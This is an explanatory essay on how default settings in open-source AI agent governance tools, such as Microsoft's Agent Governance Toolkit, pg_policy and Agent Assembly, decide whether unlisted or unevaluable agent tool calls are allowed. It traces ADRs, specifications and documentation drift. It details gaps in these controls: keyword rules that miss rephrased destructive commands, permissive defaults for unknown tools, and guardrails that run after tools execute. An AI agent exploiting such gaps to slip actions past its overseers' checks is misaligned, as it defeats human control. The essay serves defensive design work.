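# How Design Documents Keep Unsafe Defaults in Place in Open-Source AI Agent Governance Tools

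## Agents, policy engines and the documents that describe them

AI agent governance tools are programs that check what an AI agent is about to do and either allow it or block it. Several are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. The developers of such a tool must decide in advance what it does when no rule covers an action, nobody has loaded any rules, or the check itself crashes. They usually write the choice down in a design record, specification or tutorial, and other people then build on these documents. Some of these choices allow actions that the developers publicly say the tool blocks. A choice like that may also become harder to change once it appears in several documents.

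### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent works in a loop in which the model reasons about the task, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again. The tools are ordinary software and can do a wide range of things. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community blog, lists running code, calling other programs, reading databases and starting further processes.

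A tool call is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains how a call works under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server sends the agent's software a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model reads the list, picks a tool and writes the arguments. The agent's software sends the request, and the server executes it. Nothing in the protocol checks whether the agent is allowed to make the call before the server executes it.

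As an example of a call that should be checked, mosiddi gives the database command `DELETE FROM users WHERE created_at < NOW()`. The command deletes every ordinary account, because each has a creation date in the past, though it looks like a cleanup of old records.

A developer could rely on written safety instructions alone to control the model. Microsoft tested this approach in an internal evaluation with 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, and recorded a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small, and it comes from a company that offers an alternative. That alternative is a policy engine, a component outside the model that checks each proposed action against rules and allows or denies it. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026) argues for keeping the language model out of this decision because the result should not depend on variations in the model's behavior or the quality of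 a prompt.

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which contains such an engine, became public on 2 April 2026 with Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. It is open source under the MIT licence and has versions for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET. Microsoft describes the engine, Agent OS, as intercepting every agent action before execution; other packages handle agents' identities, privileges and reliability. The toolkit controls an agent's actions but not the model's text. As of April 2026 it also judged calls one at a time, so it could not recognise a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. The software is young and changes fast. Microsoft's *Agent Governance*, the package's download page, carries a warning that interfaces may change before general release. PyPI (2026), the index from which Python developers install packages, listed version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's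 command-line package on 30 May. Microsoft also publishes the project's design decisions in a numbered list, *Architecture Decision Records*, which in June 2026 held 19 accepted and 10 proposed decisions.

### One call through a policy engine

Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* begins with an agent that tries to call a tool named `execute_code`. The host, the program in which the agent runs, holds the call back and describes it to the policy engine in two named fields, `tool_name: execute_code` and `token_count: 500`. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

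The engine compares these fields with a policy, which is a file of rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a priority number. Under Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), the specification for this component, the engine sorts the rules from highest priority to lowest, and the first one whose condition holds decides the matter. The tutorial includes a sample policy for production use, `strict.yaml`, with six rules. The call fares like this against them:

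| Priority | Condition | Action | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | more than 2,048 tokens | deny | no match |
| 99 | more than 5 tool calls | deny | no match |
| 98 | tool is `execute_code` | block | match, so the engine stops here |
| 97 | tool is `run_shell` | block | not reached |
| 90 | confidence below 0.95 | deny | not reached |
| 50 | tool name is not empty | audit | not reached |

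The rule at priority 99 does not match because the host supplied no count of tool calls, and the engine treats a condition on a missing field as false. The rule at 98 then blocks the call. If the agent had asked for `web_search` instead, with the same token count, the engine would have gone down to the bottom row, where the action is audit: the call runs, and the engine logs it for review. (Block is just another name for deny.)

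If a call matches no rule, the engine checks any external rule systems that the operator has connected, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar, and applies a default action if none of them gives a usable result. For example, the tutorial's rule against destructive database commands searches a message for "drop", "delete" or "truncate" followed by the word "table", so it misses `DELETE FROM users`, the command that mosiddi warns about. In a policy with only that rule and no external system, the default action would determine whether the command runs and deletes the accounts.

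The engine only returns a decision, which has no effect on the agent unless other code acts on it. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* covers a newer policy layer intended for version 5.0. It calls the component that computes the decision the policy decision point, and the host, which applies the decision, the policy enforcement point. In the tutorial's setup, the host ends the agent's run after a denial and returns the reason.

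Every decision also produces an audit entry with the policy's name, the matching rule, the action, a timestamp and a snapshot of the fields. When the default was applied, the matching rule is left blank. An investigator who reads the entry afterwards can therefore tell that a call went through because no rule covered it.

### Defaults and failures

A default is what software does when nobody has chosen otherwise. One example is in PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design record from an agent-policy project for the PostgreSQL database. The project's tool has three modes, and a new installation starts in `log_only`, which records actions that break a rule but doesn't block them. The developers thought it risky to block working agents' actions before anyone had observed the effects, and they recommend switching to `enforce` after a trial period.

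An engine may also be unable to finish a check. It fails open if it allows the action anyway and fails closed if it denies it. For example, an engine that asks an external rule system about a payment, gets no reply and lets the payment go through has failed open. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) objects to failing open on security grounds, because an attacker who can cause errors, for instance by feeding the engine malformed fields, could get past all the rules at once. ShadowAudit's *Fail closed enforcement* describes a tool that fails closed. When the tool's check crashes, the code connecting it to the agent catches the error and blocks the call, and the agent receives an error message.

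An engine can fail closed and still allow actions by default. Failing closed means blocking when the check breaks, while the default applies when the check finishes without finding an applicable rule. Developers also differ on what counts as a failure. ShadowAudit treats a missing policy file as one, and blocks. Another project could just as reasonably treat it as the normal state of a tool that nobody has configured yet, and apply its default. Users can't tell from the phrase "fails closed" alone how an engine handles a missing policy file.

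### Architecture decision records

To find out, a user has to read what the developers wrote. The most direct source is an architecture decision record (ADR), a short dated document that gives one design decision and its reasons. Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), although he did not originate the decision log, according to *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on Martin Fowler's website. Nygard worried that developers who joined a project late and found a baffling decision could only accept or reverse it blindly if they didn't know the reasons for it.

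His format has five parts. The title is a short noun phrase with a number that the project never reuses. The context describes the pressures on the decision in neutral language. The decision is in full sentences ("We will ..."). A status line follows, and then the consequences, including the unwelcome ones. The document is one or two pages long and sits in the same repository as the code.

One example is ADR 0013 in Microsoft's list, which is dated 10 April 2026 and has the status "accepted". Under context, the developers compare failing open with failing closed when an evaluation error occurs, and their decision is to fail closed. Under consequences, they acknowledge that a mistake in a policy file will block legitimate actions until somebody fixes it. They accept this because a wrongful denial is visible at once, whereas a wrongful permission may go unnoticed.

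A record's status is "proposed" while the people concerned are still discussing it and "accepted" once they agree. By convention, a team changes or reverses an accepted decision by writing a new record instead of editing the old one. The old text stays in place, marked "deprecated" or "superseded", with a reference to its replacement. Nygard expected this to help teams change their minds, because a reader could see when the circumstances behind a decision had passed. His evidence was a few months of use by six to ten developers, all of whom said they appreciated the context.

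Microsoft uses the same four words but explains "accepted" as "implemented", which adds a claim about the code to what Nygard meant by it, that people had agreed. None of the toolkit's ADRs had the status superseded or deprecated in June 2026, but that is weak evidence of anything because the project had been public for two months. An ADR also doesn't always come before the code. The developers of AegisAgent, another open-source project that controls agents' tool calls, date the decision in *ADR-0005* (2026) to January and note that they recorded it retroactively in June.

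Maintainers and new contributors read ADRs, and the new contributors have few other ways to learn why the code is as it is. Red Hat recommends keeping the records next to the source code for that reason, and sees the greatest need for ADRs in large or scattered projects with no single architect. People who only install the software have less reason to read them.

### Specifications and conformance tests

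A normative specification is a document whose requirements bind every implementation. Its readers are the programmers who write or adapt those implementations, perhaps in another language and without ever speaking to the original team. They need to know which sentences are orders and which are advice, and for this most authors borrow a vocabulary from internet standards. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a document that programmers know as RFC 2119, defined the words as follows:

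- MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition.
- SHOULD marks a recommendation. An implementer may have valid reasons to depart from it, but has to understand and weigh the implications first. SHOULD NOT works the same way in reverse.
- MAY marks something truly optional.

Twenty years after RFC 2119, Leiba (2017) added in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that the key words have their defined meanings only in all capitals, and that a sentence can be binding without any of them.

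The specification for the toolkit's policy engine adopts this vocabulary and binds all five language versions. Its date is 16 May 2026 and its status is draft, which counts for something, since Bradner notes that the force of the words depends on the standing of the document around them. The authors also label passages. "Pure Specification" marks behaviour that every implementation must share, while "Default Implementation" marks what Microsoft's own version does and others may vary. (That is a second sense of "default", and an unhelpful one here.)

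The word MUST in a specification gives a default unusual weight. If a specification requires every implementation to allow an action in some situation, a programmer who denies it there has written a non-conforming implementation, even if denying it is prudent. Bradner recognized part of this danger when he told authors to use imperatives sparingly and to explain the security effects of ignoring them, because most implementers would not have taken part in the original discussion. He said less about the security effects of obeying them. Microsoft calls the specification for the toolkit's newer policy layer the source of truth and treats any departure from it in the code as a bug.

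A conformance test is an automated check that an implementation does what the specification requires. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* covers a suite of nine test files, one per specification, in which each test is labelled with the number of the section it checks. One baseline requirement is that an error during policy evaluation leads to a denial and a log entry. To register an implementation as conformant, an organisation runs the tests, links to the results and asks the maintainers to add it to a public list. Microsoft aims these conformance claims at regulated buyers and auditors, who want proof that somebody governed the agent. The tests can prove only that an implementation agrees with the specification, so if a clause in the specification were unsafe, an implementation would pass by reproducing it.

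### Tutorials, sample policies and public promises

Most developers first learn a tool from its tutorial, and many will start by copying a file. The toolkit's first tutorial takes 30 minutes and supplies complete policies, including `strict.yaml` and a looser one for development work. The samples are optional, but a developer who copies one into a live system adopts every value in it, including any they never looked at. mosiddi warns that users must review and customise the samples before production and that no built-in rule set is exhaustive.

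The readers of these documents now include AI coding assistants. GitHub's *Agent Safety* gives them guidelines for writing agent software, one of which is to deny an action if the check on it fails or gives an ambiguous result. AegisAgent's central promise is that it fails closed if an agent tries to execute something other than what a person approved. Its developers put this promise in `CLAUDE.md`, the usual file for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant.

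Promises of that sort make up a project's safety posture, meaning what it publicly says its software guarantees. They are usually short and appear in launch posts, on download pages and in the introductory file of a code repository. In its launch post, for example, Microsoft claims that the engine intercepts every agent action before execution. The audience is the manager or security officer deciding whether to adopt the tool, who may approve it based on that sentence without opening the specification to see what the engine does with an action after intercepting it.

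## When a default counts as unsafe

A manager who reads that a tool "fails closed" will probably expect it to block whatever nobody has approved. The computer scientist E. Glaser suggested this behaviour in 1965, and ten years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT included it, as "fail-safe defaults", among eight principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, nobody has access to anything until a rule grants it.

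"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some of the things that need protection, and those are safer closed than open. Second, people are more likely to notice a mistake that denies access than one that allows it. A mistake in a system that grants access by explicit permission tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains. If the system instead lists exclusions, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

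*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency.

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They thought a designer who breaks one should check again that the resulting trouble is either under control or unimportant.

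### A definition relative to the project's own promise

Denying an action isn't always safe, so a default can't be classed as unsafe merely because it allows one. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder could treat denied access as safe because the systems they had in mind existed to give people information. In such systems, a user whose request fails still has the information she had before, so the denial does no harm.

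When software controls physical things, shutting down or refusing a command can be dangerous. Massacci describes a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection when attackers flooded it with traffic. The heaters rebooted repeatedly to restore the connection, and eventually the heating shut down in freezing weather. He also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software and couldn't. Similarly, if an agent's job includes shutting down an overheating server, a policy engine that denies the shutdown call because no rule mentions it will leave the server running.

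An absolute definition would also classify some tools as unsafe even though they do exactly what their makers claim. For example, a monitoring tool that only records actions allows all of them, as users who only want a record would expect.

A default is unsafe if it allows something that the project's public safety promises imply it should deny. To apply this definition, a reviewer finds the relevant promise, works out what it implies for a particular situation, and checks what the software does by default in that situation. Because projects make different promises, the same line of code can be unsafe in one project and acceptable in another.

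The definition has a loophole because developers who promise nothing can't violate it, even if their tool is dangerous. But their users aren't misled about the tool. False beliefs cause much of the harm here, because an operator who thinks the engine blocks unknown actions has no reason to add another safeguard.

Deciding what a project "implies" also takes judgement, and a project may make several statements of different strength. A fair rule is to hold developers to the strongest promise that a user could read without also seeing the qualification.

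### Seven conditions in which a default decides

Operators usually think of the default as what happens when no rule matches. The developers of an engine have to choose an outcome in at least six other conditions as well:

1. No rule matches. The agent calls a tool, or uses arguments, that nobody wrote a rule for.
2. Nobody has loaded a policy. The tool may be newly installed, or the policy file may be in a different folder from the one the engine reads.
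3. The engine cannot parse a policy, usually because of a typing error. Some typing errors do less visible harm. Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference*, the manual for the policy files of a gateway that checks agents' actions, warns that a misspelled setting produces only a warning, after which the engine ignores the setting.
4. A rule names a field that the call lacks. Suppose a rule requires human approval if a tool's `path` argument contains `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, but this tool calls its argument `file`. Agent Assembly treats the condition as false, so the call goes ahead without approval. It does the same if the arguments are malformed.
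5. The evaluator throws an error. When Agent Assembly cannot evaluate an approval condition at all, it requires approval.
6. An external policy service fails. The engine asks another program, or a person, and gets no answer. The developers of the Agent Identity Protocol (2026), a proxy that sits between agents and tool servers, give a person 60 seconds to respond unless the operator changes the limit, and then fail closed.
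7. An allowlist is empty. An allowlist names what the engine permits, so an empty one could mean that it permits nothing or that nobody has set a restriction. Agent Assembly takes an empty list of network hosts to mean no restriction. An operator who tightens such a list one host at a time goes from one permitted host to all of them on deleting the last entry.

Defaults can differ, even within one project. Agent Assembly's default is cautious when an approval condition breaks but permissive when a field is missing. An operator who has read about only one of these cases could easily guess wrong about the other.

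### "Not applicable" and "indeterminate"

Access-control theory has separate terms for a request that no rule covers and a request that the engine couldn't evaluate. OASIS, a standards organisation, defines them in XACML 3.0, its standard language for access rules. An XACML engine returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means the engine has no policy that applies to the request. Indeterminate means it couldn't evaluate the request, for example because of a network error, a syntax error in the policy or a division by zero. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that carries XACML's model over to other data formats, keeps all four answers.

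A call is NotApplicable if it matches no rule or if the engine has no policy. It is Indeterminate if there is a parsing failure, a crash or an unavailable external service. A missing field can lead to either result. By default, an XACML engine treats the missing value as an empty collection, so the rule may not match. If the policy's author marks the value as mandatory, its absence makes the result Indeterminate.

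The difference matters most for rules that deny. OASIS gives the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. If the engine can't find out whether someone is a credit risk, the person may get in. (An empty allowlist fits neither term. The engine completes the check, and the only doubt is over what the list means.)

OASIS also describes deny-biased hosts, which let an action run only on Permit, and permit-biased hosts, which block an action only on Deny. Both treat NotApplicable and Indeterminate alike. But developers can also allow actions on NotApplicable and deny them on Indeterminate. The resulting engine fails closed on every error but still allows every call that no rule covers. Microsoft requires this combination in the draft specification for its toolkit.

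This is consistent, because a check that finds no rule hasn't failed. Agent Policy's *Specification*, a draft standard for recording policy decisions about agents, makes a similar distinction. Under it, an indeterminate result should fail closed unless the product defines a safe fallback, while an agent may continue after a "not applicable" result only if a separate default policy allows it. So a developer can truthfully write "fails closed" about an engine that allows everything it has no rule for, as long as "fails" refers only to errors.

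OASIS strongly recommends that policy authors add a policy that denies whatever the other policies don't cover, so that the engine returns Deny instead of NotApplicable. It acknowledges that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, but thinks this may be safe only in a closed environment, where every program writes its requests in exactly the form the rules cover. Elsewhere, a forbidden request can get through if it is spelled differently. For example, a web address still works if a percent code replaces one of its letters, but a rule written for the ordinary spelling won't match it.

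An agent is hardly a closed environment, because a language model generates the arguments and can express the same operation in many ways. For example, the tutorial rule looks for "delete" followed by "table", so it misses `DELETE FROM users`.

Even OASIS is inconsistent on this point. In its security advice, OASIS states that a host must deny access without an explicit Permit, but the section it cites also defines the permit-biased host.

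### Forty tools and an update

Suppose an agent has 40 tools and its operator considers 6 of them too dangerous to use. The operator can write 6 deny rules and set the default to allow, or write 34 allow rules and set the default to deny. The agent can use the same 34 tools either way, so no test on the existing tools would reveal a difference.

Then the supplier releases an update that adds 3 tools, one of which deletes backups.

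| | 6 deny rules, default allow | 34 allow rules, default deny |
|---|---|---|
| Usable before the update | 34 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Usable after the update | 37 of 43 | 34 of 43 |
| Can the agent delete backups? | yes | no |

The operator finds out about the new tools sooner when the default is deny, because the agent gets an error when it tries one. If the default is allow, the operator may not find out until a backup is missing. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same argument, that people quickly notice when access is wrongly refused but may not notice when it is wrongly granted.

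OASIS describes the same problem with people in place of tools. A company lets everyone in its engineering department change source code, except secretaries. The department then merges with another one, where secretaries are called "administrative assistants". Unless somebody edits the policy, the assistants can now change source code. OASIS thinks such problems are easy to avoid when one person administers all the policies, but need explicit safeguards when several people do. Agents often present the harder case because their tools come from separate tool servers, so the person who adds a tool may never have seen the policy.

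The example also shows some drawbacks of a default of deny. The operator has to write 34 allow rules instead of 6 deny rules. Changing only the default wouldn't work, because the 6 deny rules would then leave the agent with no tools. If the new tools had been harmless and useful, the agent would have had to do without them until somebody wrote 3 more rules.

### The case for permissive defaults

Blocking legitimate work is a security failure. Saltzer and Schroeder count it as one of three kinds of violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. An agent that is stopped halfway can also leave things worse than if it had never started, for instance if it takes a customer's payment and the engine then denies the call that records the order. Such denials are hard to prevent because the model picks its tools as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it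 will legitimately need.

Permissive defaults also help with adoption. Developers who install a governance tool and see their agent stop working may well remove the tool, leaving the agent unchecked. Others will write a rule that allows everything, which is worse than a permissive default with 6 good deny rules. This concern has some support in the 1975 principles, one of which is that protection must be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. OASIS also sees commercial pressure toward permissive defaults, since vendors of computing platforms ship products with maximum privilege so that they work in as many settings as possible. Customers with stricter needs then have to restrict them.

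New installations of pg_policy, a PostgreSQL project, only log violations. Its developers justify this default by the need to observe before blocking. In ADR-003, dated 10 August 2026, they cite graded enforcement in other products, such as HashiCorp's Sentinel, as a precedent. According to PGXN, pg_policy also has a middle mode, `guide`, which turns denials into advice. Operators can set the mode for individual policies, so they could block deletions from the first day and only log everything else.

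This is a good argument, partly because a default of deny requires a list of the tools the agent actually uses, and the log supplies it. In the example above, a month of logs might show that the agent had called only 15 of its 34 permitted tools, and the operator could then write a much shorter allowlist.

Someone who favours denial can accept most of this and still object to making log-only the default, because operators can switch to it when they want to observe. The Agent Identity Protocol, for example, denies unknown tools by default but has a monitor mode for dry runs. An operator who has to switch monitoring on also knows that the engine isn't blocking anything.

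A trial also has to end, but ADR-003 sets no length for it and describes no automatic switch to `enforce`. If an operator forgets to end the trial, the engine will log violations indefinitely.

A log also can't undo an action. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace prevention, and thought it sometimes could, as when an army learns that the enemy has its battle plan and draws up a new one. They added that computer systems rarely rely on this, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. The pg_policy developers list high-quality logging among the requirements of their decision, but if an agent deletes every customer account, even a perfect log won't restore them.

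The strength of the argument from availability depends a lot on the action. If the engine wrongly blocks a web search, somebody loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly allows a bank transfer, the money may be gone. The case for a permissive default is therefore convincing during a supervised trial but weak for an agent that runs unattended with tools that can delete data or make payments.

### Log-only modes, development profiles and late checks

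By the definition above, log-only mode doesn't count as an unsafe default if users know that the engine lets through even actions that break a rule. The pg_policy developers state in ADR-003 that a new installation only logs. If the project's introductory page promised that installing pg_policy blocks forbidden actions, the same default would be unsafe.

A permissive profile labelled for development is a default only if the installer selects it or the tool falls back on it when nobody has named a profile. Agent Assembly includes three sample policies, named strict, balanced and audit-only. The audit-only sample is not a problem, because it is described as enforcing nothing.

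The balanced sample is harder to judge. The developers describe it as an allowlist of common tools for trusted internal agents, and the file lists five. They recommend adding a wildcard deny entry to block all unlisted tools, but only the strict sample has one. An agent under the balanced policy can therefore presumably call unlisted tools too. Someone who takes "allowlist" in its usual sense would expect the engine to block those calls, and if it doesn't, the sample contains an unsafe default.

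A check can also detect a violation too late. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, an input guardrail checks the user's request. By default it runs in parallel with the agent, which saves time. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the kit's TypeScript documentation, warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail finds a violation. None of the seven conditions applies here, because the check finishes, finds a violation and halts the run. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the guardrail finish before the model starts.

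Developers can also attach a guardrail to a particular tool to check each call before it runs. However, these guardrails don't check calls to OpenAI's hosted tools or to some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands.

Whether the parallel default is unsafe depends on what OpenAI promises. Its developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, recommends input guardrails for blocking disallowed requests before the main model runs, which the default doesn't do. But the example that follows turns parallel running off, and OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more. The default isn't unsafe, because this qualification appears on the same page as the promise. A developer who follows the recommendation but overlooks the setting will still get less protection than expected.

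OpenAI is stricter for cybersecurity work. It tells developers to check each sensitive call before it runs, and to fail closed if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable.

### How other projects treat an unlisted tool

Developers of agent-policy software disagree on what to do with a tool that no rule mentions. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* describes a library that allows it. The library also treats unclassified tools as low-risk, so a rule that applies only to high-risk tools would miss a dangerous one that nobody had classified. The developers warn users about the permissive default in a prominent note and advise them to use the preset policy or add a catch-all deny rule in production. Because of that warning, the default isn't unsafe in the sense used here, though it is easy to misuse.

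KalGuard, another policy engine for agents, takes its default from a field named `defaultDecision`. KalGuard's *Policy Engine* sets this field to deny in the sample file and warns that a permissive default "negates the value of every rule you write". This is an exaggeration, because under a default of allow, the 6 deny rules in the 40-tool example still work and only allow rules become pointless.

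The Agent Identity Protocol denies unknown tools. So does a plug-in that connects Microsoft's toolkit to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. But Microsoft's specification for the toolkit's own engine sets the default to allow, so an operator could get opposite results for the same unlisted tool, depending on whether the plug-in or the engine checks it.

The developers of the Agent Identity Protocol and of the Strands plug-in both use "fail-closed" to describe denying an unlisted tool, which is broader than using it only for errors. A manager who knows the term from either project will expect an engine that "fails closed" to block unlisted tools. If the developers of another engine allow such tools but advertise the engine only as one that "fails closed", their default is unsafe, even if the engine reliably denies actions when something breaks.

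## Drift between documents and code, and conflict between documents and safety aims

An operator who wants to know what an engine does with an unlisted tool can check the technical documents, the code and the developers' public promises. If these disagree, the right fix depends on which is wrong.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose the developers of a policy engine promise that it blocks any action nobody has approved. The table shows four versions of their project, each with a different fault in how it handles a call that matches no rule.

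| Situation | Decision record | Tutorial | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code has left the documents behind | deny | deny | allow |
| The documents are out of date | ask a person | ask a person | deny |
| Two documents contradict each other | deny | ask a person | deny |
| Documents and code agree, but contradict the promise | allow | allow | allow |

In the first version, the developers still want the engine to deny such calls, but somebody has changed the code, perhaps while fixing a crash. They should change it back. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (Li, Soliman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing platform. A reviewer objected that a proposed change was "a layering violation" and supplied a replacement line of code, and the developer made the correction.

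In the second version, the developers decided to stop asking a person and rewrote the code, but forgot to update the documents. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) reports a similar case in Google's logging library glog. A developer renamed `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` in June 2018, but an installation page kept the old name. When the researchers pointed this out, the maintainer deleted the page.

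A program that compares documents with code can find a mismatch but can't distinguish these two faults, so somebody has to work out what the developers want now. In *Architectural Decision Enforcement*, a master's thesis on checking code against ADRs, Schellander (2026) expects the code to be at fault in most cases, but notes that a violation sometimes shows that the decision was incomplete or impractical from the start.

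In the third version, a user who learned the tool from the tutorial will wait for an approval request that never comes. According to Schellander, such contradictions can arise because teams usually write a decision in an ADR and the test that enforces it in a separate file, with no link between them. If they later revise the decision and forget the test, the test keeps enforcing the old decision.

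The fourth version has a posture conflict, meaning that the recorded default contradicts the project's stated safety posture. The engine follows the record, so users get less protection than the developers promised. A posture conflict doesn't depend on the code, so it would remain if somebody corrected the code to deny these calls but left the record alone. Users of that copy would be safe, but a programmer who wrote a new version from the record would bring the unsafe default back.

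A posture conflict is strictly a contradiction between documents, since the promise is also in a document. But it is harder to find than a contradiction between a decision record and a tutorial. The record and the tutorial can't both match the code, so anyone who compares each with the code will find that one is wrong. A promise such as "fails closed" usually names no setting or function to look up, and whoever wrote it for a launch post may never have read the decision record.

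### Drift and erosion

Researchers have studied mismatches between designs and code for more than thirty years, mostly under the names architectural drift and architectural erosion. Perry and Wolf introduced both terms in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (1992) to explain why software becomes harder to change as it ages.

In their account, erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compare to removing a load-bearing wall. Drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture, when developers break none of its rules but make changes without regard to the overall design. Drift rarely causes a disaster, but it makes the system less coherent and harder to adapt. It also makes erosion more likely, because people easily violate a design they can no longer see.

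Suppose the design of a policy engine requires every tool call to pass through the engine. A developer who lets one kind of call skip it to save time has eroded the design. The design might also leave open how the engine's connections to different agent frameworks should report a missing field, so that five connections each do it differently. This doesn't violate the design, but it makes it hard to tell which calls a rule on that field will catch.

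Many programmers now use "drift" more loosely, to mean any growing difference between a document and the code. This looser sense is useful for discussing governance tools, because a false document misleads an operator who relies on it whether or not anyone broke a design rule.

### Why developers let drift happen

In *We're Drifting Apart*, Anthony, Berntsson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 developers about drift and then surveyed 63. They used "drift" in the narrow sense, telling participants that direct violations didn't count.

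In the survey, 63% of respondents named prioritizing architecture work among the biggest challenges, and 47% named incomplete or missing documentation. One interviewee's team regularly had to choose between documenting and delivering, and almost always chose delivery. Of the survey respondents, 41% admitted that they sometimes depart from the intended design because following it would take too long, and 69% that they sometimes improvise and make assumptions about what the design should be. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to do either.

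Respondents used mostly informal methods to detect or prevent drift. Many reviewed other people's code (73%) or shared information with colleagues (68%), but only 19% checked the code against the architecture as part of each release. None of the interviewees mentioned a dedicated tool. Of nine possible guidelines, respondents most favoured writing down the reasons for decisions, which 85% rated very or extremely valuable, and then agreeing on best practices (77%).

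These are opinions, and Anthony and colleagues didn't measure whether teams that record their reasons drift less. Although 87% of respondents said they know when their code drifts from the intended design, they may overestimate how much they notice, because a developer who had missed some drift would have no reason to answer differently. Most respondents lived in Sweden or Italy and worked for companies, so volunteers on open-source projects may face different pressures.

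### Violations in code review and outdated pages

Code review, the respondents' favourite method, often works when a reviewer recognises a violation. Li and colleagues studied review comments from 2014 to 2018 on Nova and Neutron, two large components of OpenStack. They read 21,274 comments, most of them selected by keyword, and found 502 about erosion, in 472 discussions. By their count, developers dealt with the problem in 89.6% of these discussions.

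That count includes 111 proposed changes that the developers abandoned, mostly because the changes failed verification. Of the 361 changes that went into the software, developers fixed the problem in 312, or 86%, and left it in the other 49.

Reviewers probably raised many more problems than Li and colleagues found. To check their keyword search, they read 1,063 random comments that contained none of the keywords, and 7 of those were also about erosion. At that rate, the roughly 289,000 comments without keywords would contain about 1,900 more. Counting comments also leaves out violations that no reviewer noticed.

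Code review can also miss defaults because reviewers look at changes. A default that has been in the code since the first version may never come up for review, because nobody has proposed to change it.

Documentation has even less protection, because a program doesn't crash when a page about it becomes false. Tan and colleagues measured how long pages stay false. Their software finds the names of functions, variables and other code elements in a project's README and wiki. It flags a name as outdated if the code contained it when somebody last edited the page but no longer does. In 2022 they applied it to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and to 2,279 Google projects.

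Among the popular projects with checkable references, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference when scanned, and the references had been outdated for 4.7 years on average. Over the full history of 800 popular projects, 82.3% had been outdated at some point. Only 5.4% of Google's projects were outdated when scanned, possibly because they are smaller.

These figures make documentation look worse than it is, because a project counts as outdated if it has even one outdated reference. Only 3.9% of the individual references in the popular projects were outdated. The software also flags some references that are not outdated. Tan and colleagues notified 15 Google projects of outdated references. Four responded positively, four replied that nothing was wrong, and seven had not answered by publication.

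The software also misses false statements if the names in them still exist in the code. Suppose a page states that `default_action` denies unlisted tools, and a developer then switches the default to allow. The page still passes the check because the name `default_action` hasn't changed. For a policy engine, this error is far more dangerous than an outdated setting name.

### How projects use decision records

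Research on ADRs has focused more on how people use them than on whether they are accurate. In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub and found that few projects used ADRs, although the number was growing every year. About half of the repositories with ADRs held only one to five, which they took as a sign that the teams had tried the idea without fully adopting it. Where projects used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period.

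Their collection of 921 repositories has since become a standard dataset. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether language models can spot code that breaks a recorded decision.

*Architecture Decision Records: Adoption, Impact, and Developer Engagement in Open-Source Software* (Garcia de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, International Conference on Software Architecture, June 2026) covers 921 repositories from earlier ADR studies. The repositories contained 5,800 records, about six each. Microsoft's toolkit had 29 records in June 2026, well above that average.

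About 63% of the records were marked "accepted", or an equivalent, when they were created. Garcia de Santana Junior and colleagues conclude that the developers bypassed the deliberation that an ADR is meant to capture. Some teams may have discussed the decision elsewhere, such as in a chat or a meeting, and written the record afterwards. But later readers can't see that discussion, so they can't tell from "accepted" whether anyone compared a default with the project's safety promises.

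The same researchers looked for correlations between ADRs and measures of project quality, such as signs of poor code structure and the time taken to resolve reported problems. None of the measures concerned safety. The correlations were mostly small, although supporters expect ADRs to keep a design intact. Even large correlations wouldn't have shown that ADRs caused an improvement.

### Code and documents in the age of coding agents

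The studies up to 2024 describe software written largely by and for people. Newer work covers code that AI agents write and documents they read.

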